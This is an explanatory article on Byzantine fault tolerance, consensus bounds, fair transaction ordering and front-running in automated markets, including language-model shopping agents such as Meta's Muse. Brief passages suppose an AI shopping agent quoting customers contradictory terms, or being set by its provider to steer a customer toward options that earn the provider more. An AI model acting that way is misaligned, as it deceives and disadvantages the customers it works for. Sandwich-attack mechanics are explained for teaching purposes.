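# Byzantine faults and coordination failures among autonomous agents in automated markets

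## Automated markets, their agents and Byzantine faults

In an automated market, computer programs make offers, accept them and record who owns what. The programs that trade are called agents. Each acts for a person or firm, called its principal, without asking for approval at each step. Many agents run on a few lines of fixed arithmetic, while language-model agents make decisions using a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In any sizable market, some of these programs will break, some will work from false information and some will serve principals who want to cheat. The rest still have to agree on who bought what, at what price and in what order.

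Computer scientists have worked on that kind of agreement since the late 1970s, under the name of Byzantine fault tolerance. A participant with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including lying, staying silent or telling different parties different things. The theory began with aircraft computers and now underlies many blockchains. In a market, it can protect the record when some of the machines that keep it are faulty, but a trader who faces a dishonest counterparty needs other protection.

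### Three kinds of automated market

Electronic exchanges are the oldest kind of automated market. On Nasdaq, an American stock exchange, trading firms' algorithms send their orders to a central program called the matching engine, which pairs buyers with sellers, broadly by best price and then by time of arrival. If two algorithms both try to buy the last hundred shares on offer at $50, the engine's sequence determines which one gets them, so the algorithms don't need to agree between themselves. The competing traders all rely on one regulated company to keep the record.

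A blockchain market has no such company. A blockchain is a record that many independently run machines, its record-keepers, copy and extend by agreement. Each record-keeper (also called a replica or validator) holds a copy of the record and votes on changes to it. On Uniswap, a market on the Ethereum blockchain, bots trade with a contract, a program stored on the blockchain that anyone can call and that runs as written. In its simplest version, the contract holds a pool of two currencies and, fees aside, keeps the product of the two amounts constant. In a pool of 10 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 20,000 dollar tokens, the product is 200,000. A bot that takes out one ether must bring the dollar side up to 200,000 / 9, or about 22,222, so it pays about $2,222. The next bot to take out one ether must bring it up to 200,000 / 8, or 25,000, so it pays about $2,778. If two bots send this order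 at the same moment, the one whose trade the record-keepers enter second therefore pays about $556 more, solely because of the sequence.

In the newest kind of market, language-model agents buy and sell for ordinary people. Meta launched one such agent, Muse, in September 2026. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) describes a Reuters test that November, in which journalists gave Muse $200 and asked it to buy presents for five invented relatives, with delivery by 23 November. It bought five items, including a pair of sneakers for $68 and headphones for $33.73, and stayed within the budget. Two arrived in time, two came a day late and one had still not arrived when Reuters published. Muse hit a dead end eleven times while finalising purchases. It tried three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from the cosmetics chain Ulta, failed, and bought from Sephora instead. Ulta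 said that automated security on its site had blocked some of Muse's requests, but Meta said it was inaccurate to claim that Ulta was blocking Muse. The two companies disagreed about why the sale had failed, even though it involved only one buyer's agent and one shop. Muse also asked for approval before completing purchases, so under the strict definition it was not acting as an agent at that step.

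### How far shopping agents have spread

Algorithms on exchanges and bots on blockchains are long established, but language-model agents that pay for things are new. The figures for late 2026 need some care because use of these agents is growing very fast but is still low.

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live data from a company that sells fraud prevention to online shops, puts the orders that agents placed between 26 and 30 November at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. That level was probably very low. Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, saw agent orders at 55% of the retailers it examined but put agents' share of all purchases well below 1%, according to COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*, a Turkish news article. If that share held on Forter's network too, agents there placed fewer than one order in ten thousand the year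 before, so even a small absolute increase would give a large multiple. COINTURK also cites figures that make Black Friday look less like a breakthrough for agents. Their spending through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, rose by 95% from the previous Friday, while US online retail spending as a whole more than tripled, by Adobe's count.

Survey results are consistent with this. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* cites a Salesforce finding that 8% of US shoppers use agents for purchases and compares it with 39% in China. The Chinese figure comes from a different company's report, and the two surveys may not have asked the same question. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them.

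HUMAN Security, a firm that screens visitors to websites, found that 85% of agents' requests in October went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout and payment pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. The checkout and payment share was down from 2.4% in September, but total requests grew about 2.6 times over the same month, so the number of requests to those pages roughly doubled. Each request is a page load or a search, though, and an agent that compares shops will load many product pages for each thing it buys.

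How agents buy probably matters more for the soundness of these markets than how often they buy. In the week of 23 November, 80% of agent orders on Forter's network went through the shop's own web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a person would. The other 20% went through a commerce protocol, an interface through which the shop gives the agent a checkout made for programs. In the week of 7 September, before Forter first detected Muse, only 15% had gone through web pages. An agent on a web page looks much like the hostile automation that shops try to keep out, and shops have reacted in different ways. Amazon cut Muse off, United Airlines banned third-party agents from booking flights, and Walmart plans to let Muse in on its own terms, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. Forter's figures count buyers' agents, and the seller is usually still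 an ordinary web shop.

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, which sets out principles on transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) notes that the principles are non-binding and have no timetable. It also reports the banks' view that agents have moved from closed trials to pilots with real transactions and some early expansion. ING's *AI can now shop for you if you let it* describes one such transaction, in which an AI assistant suggested concert tickets, the customer picked an option and approved it, and the assistant carried out the steps through to payment.

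Two of the banks' worries concern faulty agents. The first, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), is that criminals may compromise or impersonate agents and merchants, and it is unclear who bears the loss when something goes wrong. The second, which InfoCom reports, is that even without criminal interference, a provider may let the customer's own agent favour an option that serves the customer less well. The provider may earn a higher commission on that product, or need less computing for that way of paying.

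### The Byzantine generals

The theory of Byzantine faults takes its name from a story about generals who have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. They must all attack or all retreat, because an attack by only some of them would be worse than either. Some of the generals may be traitors. Suppose there are nine generals who have agreed to follow the majority, and that four loyal generals favour attack and four favour retreat. The ninth, a traitor, sends a vote for attack to the first four and a vote for retreat to the others. Each loyal general now counts five votes for his own preference and follows the rule, so half the army attacks alone and is defeated. The traitor achieves this without forging any messages, simply by sending different votes to different generals.

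The problem came from aircraft computing. In 1978 Robert Shostak, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International in California, was working on SIFT, a NASA-sponsored project to build a reliable flight computer out of several general-purpose ones that exchanged messages. Nobody knew how many computers such a system needed if some of them could send arbitrary nonsense to the rest. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Shostak and his colleagues Marshall Pease and Leslie Lamport showed that, without signatures on the messages, it needed more than three times as many computers as there were faulty ones. Lamport then devised the generals to make the problem easier to grasp. He first made them Albanian, but a colleague, Jack Goldberg, suggested a nationality less likely to offend anyone, and they became Byzantine in the three men's second paper, *The Byzantine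 Generals Problem* (1982).

That second paper simplifies the story to a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, and it sets two conditions. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. Neither condition requires the order to be a good one. A commander who sends the same foolish order to everyone satisfies both, and so does a faulty sensor that reports the same wrong altitude to every computer on the aircraft. This matters to traders because the conditions do not stop a lie that reaches everyone in the same form.

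### One camera, two buyers, four record-keepers

A small market illustrates what this kind of agreement can do. A seller's agent offers one camera, and two buyers' agents, A and B, both want it. Four record-keepers hold the market's record, and under the market's rules the camera belongs to the buyer named in that record.

A record-keeper that stops and does nothing more has a crash fault. One with a Byzantine fault may instead keep running and tell one colleague that it has entered A as the buyer and another that it has entered B. Sending conflicting statements to different parties is called equivocation. It is a large part of why Byzantine faults are much harder to survive than crashes, since each recipient sees a message that looks normal. Equivocation does not require malice. A failing circuit can put out a voltage that one receiver reads as a one and another as a zero, and engineers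 observed occasional Byzantine errors during endurance tests of the US Navy's Virginia-class submarines. A language-model agent that quotes two customers contradictory terms because their conversations ran differently has also equivocated, whatever its principal intended. "Honest" is also a technical term, meaning that a participant follows the protocol, whatever its motives.

The record-keepers need consensus, which means that all honest participants agree on one value (here the buyer's name) or on one order of events. Protocol designers divide consensus into separate guarantees. Safety means that honest participants never decide conflicting things, so one honest record-keeper never enters A as the buyer while another enters B. Liveness means that they eventually decide. Either guarantee is trivial to provide alone, since four machines that never enter a sale satisfy safety, and four that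 each enter the first name to arrive satisfy liveness. A protocol that always entered A would provide both, even on days when A had made no offer, so designers add validity, which requires the decided value to be legitimate, for example one that an honest participant proposed.

### Three ways for the sale to go wrong

**The record-keepers disagree.** A and B accept the seller's price within a few milliseconds of each other. Messages travel at different speeds, so record-keepers 1 and 2 hear from A first and record-keeper 3 hears from B first. Record-keeper 4 is Byzantine. Under the market's simple rule, each record-keeper goes with the majority of the four entries, including its own, and breaks a tie in favour of the buyer it heard from first. Record-keeper 4 reports "A" to the first two and "B" to the third. The first two count three entries for A and one for B, so they enter A. The third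 counts two for each, so it enters B. Each buyer can now point to an honest record-keeper that lists them as the camera's owner.

Fault-tolerant agreement addresses this failure. Under a sound protocol, the three honest record-keepers settle on one buyer and keep to that decision, whatever the fourth does. Such a protocol needs at least four record-keepers to tolerate one Byzantine fault under the usual assumptions. It does not determine who was really first, a question that may have no answer while messages are still in flight.

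**The seller's agent promises the camera twice.** This time all four record-keepers are honest. The seller's agent writes "yours for $400" to A and "yours for $420" to B, in two private conversations. This is equivocation again, but by a trader, and it results in a double sale, in which one item is committed to two counterparties. The record-keepers never see either promise. When the seller's agent later registers the sale to B, they enter it promptly and unanimously. A may already have paid, but the record contains no trace of A's claim.

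Agreement among the record-keepers starts to help once the market's rules say that a promise counts only after they have recorded it. The promise to A is then on record, so when the promise to B arrives, every honest record-keeper can see that the camera is already promised and refuses to record a second sale. The six banks want a step in this direction. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they are asking for shopping transactions to carry an auditable record of what the customer told the agent to do. Such a record would help settle a dispute between a customer and an agent, but it would catch a double sale only if it also included the seller's commitments and both buyers' agents could check them before paying.

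Even a complete record does not prevent every kind of cheating. The seller's agent can offer the same camera in a second market whose record-keepers have no record of the first. It can describe a broken camera as new, in identical words to everyone, and all four record-keepers will store the false description. It can also keep the money without delivering the camera, so a market needs separate systems for payment, delivery and liability.

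Fault-tolerance limits count record-keepers, not traders. A protocol that survives one faulty participant in four survives one faulty record-keeper in four. Even a thousand dishonest traders need not disrupt the agreement if they control none of the machines that vote. But the agreement gives those traders' victims little beyond an accurate history of what the record-keepers were told. The two groups can overlap, for instance when trading firms run the record-keepers themselves, and a designer then has to count each such firm as both a trader and a record-keeper.

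**Everyone follows the rules and the market still breaks down.** In this case, every record-keeper is honest, every promise is recorded and no agent lies. A's rule is to offer 5% more than the best rival offer, because its principal treats a rival's offer as evidence of what the camera is worth. B's principal gave it the same rule for the same reason. Neither rule sets a maximum price, so from a first offer of $400, twenty further offers take the price past $1,060, and the bidding continues.

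In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook on fruit flies. He worked out that the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, while the second seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each full round of repricing raised both prices by roughly 27%, and they peaked above $23 million. Both programs were working as their owners had set them to.

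Byzantine fault tolerance cannot prevent a failure like this one, because it works by outvoting participants that depart from the protocol, and here every participant follows it. Forty record-keepers would agree on every absurd price just as firmly as four. Liveness guarantees only that the record-keepers reach decisions about whatever the agents submit. If A and B each have a rule to wait until the other has bid, they submit nothing and the camera goes unsold. The remedies for both breakdowns are rules for the agents and the market: a ceiling on what an agent may spend, a deadline for bids, and a limit on how far a price may move before trading pauses.

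## Deciding what the agents have to agree on

Agreement takes machines, messages and time, so market designers should first find out which facts need it. In most cases, that depends on who may change the fact and whether it matters which of two nearly simultaneous changes the record-keepers apply first. If A and B pay different bills from separate accounts, every balance comes out the same in either order. But the order decides who owns a camera if both accept the same offer to sell it.

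| Fact to settle | Who may change it | Weakest agreement that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a payment from A's account went through | A alone | One consistent sequence of A's own payments, without consensus |
| Whether a payment from an account with k owners went through | Any of the k owners | Consensus among those k |
| Who owns the camera, if the seller picks the buyer | The seller alone | One consistent sequence of the seller's own transfers |
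| Who owns the camera, if the first buyer to accept gets it | Any buyer | Consensus on which acceptance came first |
| The price on an exchange | Anyone who trades there | Consensus on the order of all trades in that item |
| Who won a sealed-bid auction | Any bidder | Consensus on which bids came in before the close |
| Whether the goods arrived, or what the item costs elsewhere | Nobody inside the market | Consensus on who reported what, plus some reason to believe the report |

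### Payments need less than consensus

*The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) proved that when each account has one owner, record-keepers can stop owners from spending the same money twice without agreeing on a single order for all payments. Bitcoin and most of its successors do put every payment into such an order, and their designers generally assumed this was necessary to prevent double spending.

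They used the consensus number, a measure from the computer scientist Maurice Herlihy. An object's consensus number is the largest number of processes (running programs) that can reach consensus using only objects of that type and ordinary memory that all of them can read and write. Ordinary memory has a consensus number of 1, so it cannot guarantee agreement between even two processes if one of them may crash. A payment system in which every account has one owner also has a consensus number of 1.

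The proof gives each owner a slot in the shared memory, where it posts its outgoing payments. To pay, the owner reads all the slots at once, adds up what has come into its account, subtracts what has gone out, and posts the new payment if the balance covers it. Other people may post payments between the reading and the posting, but they can only add money to this account, because nobody else can withdraw from it. The balance therefore still covers the payment when the owner posts it. The argument fails if two owners share an account, since both can read a balance of $500 and then each post a payment of $400.

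An account with k owners has a consensus number of exactly k. Guerraoui and colleagues showed that it cannot be lower by using such an account to choose among its owners' proposals. In an example with three owners and a balance of $6, each owner first writes its proposal where the others can read it. Owner 1 then tries to withdraw $5, owner 2 $4 and owner 3 $3. Any two of these sums total at least $7, so whichever withdrawal is processed first succeeds and the others fail. The remaining balance of $1, $2 or $3 matches the number of the owner whose withdrawal succeeded, so everyone reads the balance and adopts that owner's proposal. Because a shared account can produce consensus among its owners, it cannot be built from anything too weak for that consensus. The consensus number also cannot be higher than k, because consensus among the k owners is enough to run the account. They use it to choose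 each payment in turn.

*The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* then extends the result from shared memory to machines that exchange messages and may be Byzantine. Each owner broadcasts its payments in a way that guarantees all honest machines receive the same payments in the same order. Each payment also references the incoming payments it relies on. If Bob has nothing, receives $5 from Alice and sends $5 to Carol, his payment references Alice's, and every machine applies hers first. In a preliminary deployment on up to 100 machines, this design handled 1.5 to 6 times as many payments as one based on consensus. The owners of a shared account still have to settle their conflicts, but the rest of the system works the same however they do it. *CryptoConcurrency* (2022) suggests that two people who share an account could settle theirs by phone.

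### FastPay, a payment system without consensus

Baudet, Danezis and Sonnino (2020), in *FastPay*, built a payment system on this idea at Facebook. It has 3f + 1 record-keepers, of which up to f may be Byzantine, and they never talk to one another. The payer's software carries all the messages:

1. The payer signs an order that names the recipient, the amount and a sequence number, and sends it to every record-keeper.
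2. Each record-keeper checks the signature, the sequence number and the balance, and checks that no other payment from this account is pending. It then marks the order as pending, signs it and sends it back.
3. The payer collects signatures from a quorum of 2f + 1 record-keepers. Together they form a certificate, and a shop that sees it can hand over the goods, because nobody can now cancel the payment.
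4. The payer or the shop sends the certificate to the record-keepers, which move the money and free the account for its next payment.

Suppose there are four record-keepers, one of them Byzantine, and a payer signs two orders with the same sequence number, one to A and one to B. Each certificate needs three signatures, so at least two must come from honest record-keepers. There are only three honest ones and each signs only one of the orders, so A and B cannot both get a certificate. If two honest record-keepers sign for A, one signs for B and the Byzantine one stays silent, neither gets a certificate and the payer's money may be frozen permanently.

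A consensus protocol would have had to choose between the conflicting transfers here. FastPay can leave the conflict unresolved because the only account it locks belongs to the party that equivocated. That is a reasonable penalty for a thief, but a buggy agent that reuses a sequence number would lock its principal's account too.

In laboratory tests the system handled up to 160,000 payments a second with four record-keepers and about 80,000 with twenty, on rented machines that cost less than $4,000 a month each. With ten record-keepers, a payer on the same continent waited 43 milliseconds for a certificate when all ten were working and 47 when three were down. These are best-case figures because the prototype kept its data in memory instead of saving it to disk, and Baudet and colleagues measured the waiting times on lightly loaded machines. Dropping consensus made some maintenance harder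 because, without a common order, the record-keepers have no natural moment to switch together to a new list of members.

### Where a common order is unavoidable

FastPay cannot swap securities for money in one step. Such a swap links accounts with different owners, and Baudet and colleagues note that it needs operations with a consensus number of 2.

Whether the sale of a camera requires consensus depends on how the buyer is chosen. If the seller's agent chooses the buyer, the camera is like money in an account with one owner, and record-keepers that followed FastPay's rules would certify at most one transfer of it. If the seller instead posts an offer that the first buyer to accept can take, the camera is like money in an account that any buyer can empty. The result for shared accounts then applies, and all the possible buyers need consensus among themselves. Strangers who may come and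 go at any moment cannot easily run a protocol together, so the market's record-keepers run it on their behalf.

An exchange's order book, its list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, is open to everyone, like a Uniswap pool. Each trade uses up offers that the next trader might have taken, just as each purchase from the pool raises the price for the next buyer. A sealed-bid auction requires less agreement because the order in which bids arrive doesn't affect which is highest. The record-keepers need to agree only on which bids beat the deadline. They need consensus on that because counting a late high bid could change the winner.

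A market can therefore limit its use of resource-intensive agreement. Camera orders and sneaker orders can go into separate sequences as long as no agent makes one purchase conditional on the other.

### Three record-keepers and no fair order

Consensus gives the record-keepers a single order of transactions, but that order need not be fair. In most protocols in use, a leader proposes the order and the others check that the proposal is valid. A dishonest leader can put a friend's purchase first without violating safety or liveness, as long as everyone records the same sequence.

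One remedy is to order messages by arrival, so that x goes before y if most record-keepers received x first. Suppose x, y and z are three buyers' acceptances of one camera, all three record-keepers are honest, and messages travel at different speeds.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeper 1 | x | y | z |
| Record-keeper 2 | y | z | x |
| Record-keeper 3 | z | x | y |

Record-keepers 1 and 3 received x before y, 1 and 2 received y before z, and 2 and 3 received z before x. No single order matches all three of these majorities. The order xyz, for example, puts x ahead of z, although two of the three record-keepers received z first. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

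Kelkar, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus*, proved that no protocol can guarantee safety, liveness and strict fairness by arrival together unless messages from traders arrive within tight time limits. They therefore relax "before" to "no later than". If at least a fraction γ (gamma) of the record-keepers received transaction x before transaction y, x must not land in a later block than y. Transactions caught in a cycle go into the same block.

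The Aequitas protocols work in three stages. Each record-keeper broadcasts the order in which it received transactions, in a way that prevents it from sending different orders to different recipients. The record-keepers then agree on whose lists will count for a given transaction. Finally, each record-keeper draws a graph with an arrow from transaction x to transaction y wherever enough lists put x first, merges every cycle into a single point, and reads the order from the resulting graph.

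This kind of fairness requires more record-keepers. If message delays have no known limit, tolerating f faulty record-keepers requires a total of more than 4f / (2γ − 1), where γ is the share of record-keepers that must receive two transactions in the same order for the rule to apply. Tolerating one faulty record-keeper therefore takes five in total if all of them must receive the transactions in the same order (γ = 1), and nine if three quarters are enough. In Aequitas, a transaction may also have to wait for later ones to arrive before the protocol can place it. *Themis* (2023) removes that wait and needs at least 4f + 1 record-keepers.

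When a block holds a cycle, a separate rule has to decide who gets the camera. *Breaking Cycles for Scalable Fair Ordering in Blockchain Systems* (2026) gives the usual solution, a fixed rule such as sorting by transaction identifier. *Condorcet Attack Against Fair Transaction Ordering* (Vafadar and Khabbazian, 2023) shows that a trader can exploit this by creating a cycle on purpose, with as few as two otherwise legitimate transactions, even when every record-keeper is honest. The cycle can trap other people's transactions that were sent well apart and had a clear order.

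Timestamps don't reliably show which order came first, because faulty record-keepers can lie about the time, and *Proof-Carrying Fair Ordering* (2025) adds that honest clocks drift apart. No rule based on arrival time helps a trader with a slow connection. On stock exchanges, trading firms have built microwave links and placed their computers next to the exchange's to get their orders in first.

### Trading on the power to set the order

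In the Uniswap pool of 10 ether and 20,000 dollar tokens, the first buyer of one ether paid about $2,222 and the second about $2,778. A bot that sees a trader's order waiting can exploit that gap by buying one ether first, so that the trader pays the higher price. The bot then sells its ether back to the pool for $2,778, making $556 before fees, which is exactly what the trader overpaid. Trading ahead of a known order is called front-running, and this version, with one trade on each side of the victim's, is a sandwich attack. A price limit of $2,300 on the trader's order would have stopped the attack, but the trader would have bought nothing.

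*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) documented an economy of such bots on Ethereum. The bots competed for earlier places in the order by bidding up the fees they paid to miners, who kept the network's record at the time. The paper named the profit available from controlling the order "miner extractable value", now usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV. It also warned that this profit could endanger the record itself, because in many cases the bots' revenue from one simple kind of trade far exceeded what a miner earned for adding a block, and could pay for an attack on the agreement.

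Specialised builders now assemble Ethereum's blocks, and the record-keeper whose turn it is usually takes the block that pays it most. Two builders produce nearly 80% of blocks, according to Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*. Using data from October 2024, they tested what predicts a transaction's place in its block. In the results they report for 1 October, arrival time had no significant effect. They also estimated that guaranteeing a place in the first quarter of the block would take an extra fee of about 20 cents per transaction, or nearly $7.2 million over the month's 35.8 million transactions. Only a quarter of transactions can be in the first quarter, so this total is better read as a price for priority than as money that traders lost.

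Estimates of the losses vary widely. For the same month, Mizrach and Yoshida put the damage from sandwich attacks at about $11.3 million by extrapolating from the rate between 2020 and 2022, while the data firm EigenPhi put the attackers' net profit at only $337,000. Both figures could be roughly right, because the attackers paid about $7.9 million in fees on their closing trades, so most of the gain went to whoever controlled the order of transactions. Profit figures also need checking individually. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* describes a listing of $4.7 million in monthly sandwich profits in which three attacks accounted for 99% of the total, probably because of an accounting error.

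Larger sums come from racing to trade against a blockchain market whose price lags behind an ordinary exchange's. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) estimates that 19 firms made $233.8 million this way between August 2023 and March 2025, or about $12 million a month. Some of that trading brings prices back into line, which helps other traders, so counting the whole sum as harm would be wrong.

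Hiding orders until they are final would remove the bot's information, but somebody usually still sees them. The Solana blockchain has no public list of waiting orders, and most go straight to the record-keeper that will build the next block. Protos' *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* (2026) reports an investigator's allegation that a large operator, Everstake, sells a feed of pending trades and pays other record-keepers to contribute to it. Everstake says it filters out this kind of use and does not encourage front-running. Those who see orders early can also exploit bots, and in 2023 a block proposer used this access to steal from them.

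### Reports from outside the record

The market's own rules establish ownership and order, so a unanimous record cannot be wrong about who owns the camera. Delivery, however, is a physical event. When a courier's system reports that the parcel arrived, consensus ensures that every honest record-keeper stores the same report, but the report may be wrong and the parcel still in a depot.

Adding record-keepers helps if each can look for itself, but not if they all copy one source. Suppose five record-keepers look up the price of ether. The three honest ones find $2,000, $2,001 and $2,003, while the two faulty ones both report $1. The median, or middle value, is $2,000. As long as fewer than half of the readings are faulty, the median always lies within the range of the honest ones. But if all five read the price from the same exchange and someone manipulates that exchange, the honest readings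 will all be wrong.

Mistakes of this kind can move a lot of money. On blockchain lending markets, bots can repay part of a borrower's debt and take the collateral at a discount once its recorded value falls too low. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) notes that these forced sales are often triggered by updates from a price oracle, a service that feeds outside prices into the record. If the oracle mistakenly reports half the true price of ether, honest record-keepers will still agree on the resulting sales and carry them out promptly.

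A delivery usually has few witnesses, and most of them have a stake in the outcome. The seller gains by claiming that the parcel arrived, and the buyer gains by denying it. The agents can agree on who signed which statement and when, and the market's rules can act on that record, for example by paying the seller after seven days unless the buyer objects. Someone outside this process still has to judge any objection.

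### One operator or many record-keepers

A single operator, such as Nasdaq, has no votes to split or cycles to resolve, and a backup machine can take over after a crash. Central banks run their large payment systems this way. In 2018 the euro area's TARGET2 system handled an average of about 10 payments a second and had capacity for 500. The design has no technical defence against the operator itself, which can alter the record, refuse an order or trade ahead of its customers.

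Courts and regulators provide the defence instead. In 2004 the major market-making firms on the New York Stock Exchange, which handled customers' orders and also traded for themselves, paid more than $240 million in fines for trading ahead of those customers. The case shows that front-running can happen without a blockchain, and that a market has an advantage when the authorities can identify and fine those responsible.

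Replicated record-keepers remove the dependence on any one machine or firm. With four of them, the record survives if one crashes, sends false messages or goes bankrupt. Going by FastPay's prices, four machines would cost less than $16,000 a month, so hardware is not the main expense. The record-keepers also have to decide who may join, replace lost keys, upgrade their software together and make sure that they will not all fail for the same reason. Where the market needs consensus, reaching it also limits speed. Most of the systems that Baudet and colleagues surveyed in 2020 handled between 1,000 and 10,000 transactions a second. Replication alone does not prevent front-running by the leader or false reports from outside.

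The case for a single operator is strongest when that operator could ruin the trade even with a replicated record. A web shop that sells its own stock gains nothing from having three other firms certify an order, because it can still decline to ship. Replication makes most sense when rival firms trade with each other, none would accept another's books, and no single court has authority over them all. It also protects more when the asset exists only in the record, as a token does, because the record-keepers deliver the asset by agreeing to record the transfer.

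An intermediate option, which takes fewer resources, is to have a single operator sign a numbered receipt for every order it accepts. If it gives two traders different receipts with the same number, the two receipts together prove that it equivocated. Traders get this proof only after the damage is done, and only if they compare receipts, so the arrangement suits markets where the operator has a reputation or a deposit to lose. A market can also use different arrangements for different facts, with one operator matching the orders and several record-keepers holding the money.

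## Calculating how many faulty participants an agreement can survive

Designers of a market that keeps its record on several machines have to decide how many machines it needs. If at most f machines may be faulty, they look for the smallest total number of machines, n, that can tolerate those faults. The answer depends on what a faulty machine may do, whether messages are signed, and how promptly they arrive.

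In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known limit, say two seconds, so a record-keeper that has received nothing after two seconds knows that the sender is faulty. In an asynchronous network, messages eventually arrive but can take any amount of time, so a record-keeper can't tell a faulty sender from a slow message. In a partially synchronous network, a limit exists, but either nobody knows what it is or it starts to hold only at some unknown moment. Designers of systems that run over the internet usually assume partial synchrony, because internet messages arrive on time most of the time but are occasionally late.

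### Three record-keepers and one liar

Suppose a market has three record-keepers, a synchronous network and no signatures. The seller's agent tells record-keeper 1 which buyer gets the camera, and record-keeper 1 passes the name on to the other two. As with the generals, the honest record-keepers must all enter the same name. If record-keeper 1 is honest, that must be the name it sent.

Record-keeper 2 now receives "A" from record-keeper 1, while record-keeper 3 reports that record-keeper 1 told it "B". There are two explanations:

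- Record-keeper 3 is faulty. Record-keeper 1 sent "A" to both, so record-keeper 2 must enter A.
- Record-keeper 1 is faulty. It sent "A" to record-keeper 2 and "B" to record-keeper 3, which passed this on truthfully.

Record-keeper 2 receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to enter A in both. By the same reasoning, record-keeper 3, which received "B" directly, has to enter B in case record-keeper 2 is the faulty one. If record-keeper 1 is faulty, the two honest record-keepers have given the camera to different buyers.

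Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, make this argument and then advise readers to be very suspicious of it, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. One might wonder, for instance, whether a few more rounds of questions would expose the liar. A method from Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, removes that doubt. Take two copies of each record-keeper's program and connect the six in a ring, in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Give one copy of program 1 the name A and the other copy the name B. Every program runs correctly and exchanges messages with two neighbours, as it would in the real market. Now look at the 2 and the 3 that follow the copy of program 1 holding A:

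- For that copy of 1 and its neighbour 2, the ring is indistinguishable from a market where both are honest and a faulty record-keeper 3 imitates everything else. Program 2 must therefore enter A.
- Program 3's other neighbour is the copy of 1 that holds B. For these two, the ring looks like a market where record-keeper 2 is faulty, so program 3 must enter B.
- Programs 2 and 3 are also neighbours. For them, the ring looks like a market where record-keeper 1 is faulty, so they must enter the same name.

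No program can meet all of these demands, however many rounds it runs.

### From three record-keepers to 3f + 1

Suppose a protocol let six record-keepers reach agreement even if two were faulty. Three companies could then run two record-keepers each. A single dishonest company would control only two, so the protocol would bring the two honest companies to agreement, which the proof for three participants rules out. The same reasoning excludes every protocol that would survive f faults with 3f or fewer record-keepers, because three companies can always divide them so that each runs at most f. Surviving f Byzantine faults without signatures therefore requires at least 3f + 1 record-keepers.

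Four record-keepers are enough to tolerate one faulty one. Each of the three that received a name from record-keeper 1 repeats it to the other two. Each then records the majority among the three names it holds, or "no sale" if there is no majority. If record-keeper 1 is honest, at least two of the three names are correct. If it is faulty, the other three are all honest and hold the same three names, so they reach the same result.

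To handle more faults, Lamport and colleagues apply this relaying recursively, which takes f + 1 rounds and a rapidly growing number of messages. By their formula, four record-keepers send 9 messages, seven send 156 and ten send 3,609. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, found a method whose message count grows no faster than the fifth power of n but which takes 4f + 4 rounds.

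Since f must be a whole number, adding a record-keeper doesn't always raise the limit. Four, five or six record-keepers can survive one Byzantine fault, seven to nine can survive two, and ten can survive three.

Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't lower the bound. Suppose three record-keepers had a protocol that always brought the honest ones' prices within $10 of each other, and within $10 of the price sent if the sender was honest. They could use it to sell the camera, with record-keeper 1 sending $100 to mean A and $200 to mean B. A recipient that ended at $110 or less would enter A, and one that ended at $190 or more would enter B. A recipient in between would copy the other recipient's choice, or enter "no sale" if the other was undecided too. This would solve the problem already proved unsolvable for three, so no such price protocol exists.

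In the earlier example, the median of five ether prices stayed within the honest range despite two faulty reports only because everyone used the same five reports. If a faulty record-keeper can report $1 to one peer and $5,000 to another, the record-keepers first have to agree on what it reported. Without signatures, agreement requires at least seven record-keepers if two may be faulty.

### Why two quorums share an honest member

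Most protocols in use count votes. A record-keeper enters a sale once a quorum has voted for it, as with the certificates in FastPay. If two buyers could each collect a quorum for the same camera, the market would have sold it twice.

Any two groups of q members drawn from n record-keepers share at least 2q − n members, because the groups have 2q places between them and only n record-keepers to fill them. With n = 3f + 1 and q = 2f + 1, the overlap is at least (4f + 2) − (3f + 1) = f + 1. At most f record-keepers are faulty, so at least one member of the overlap is honest, and an honest record-keeper votes for only one buyer.

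With four record-keepers and one possible fault, a quorum is three. The groups {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share record-keepers 2 and 3, and only one of those can be faulty. With seven record-keepers and two possible faults, a quorum is five. The groups {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {3, 4, 5, 6, 7} share three members, and at most two of those can be faulty.

Faulty record-keepers may never vote, so a protocol that waits for more than n − f votes may wait forever. Liveness therefore requires a quorum size q ≤ n − f, while safety requires 2q − n ≥ f + 1. Substituting the largest permitted quorum, n − f, into the safety condition gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1 again.

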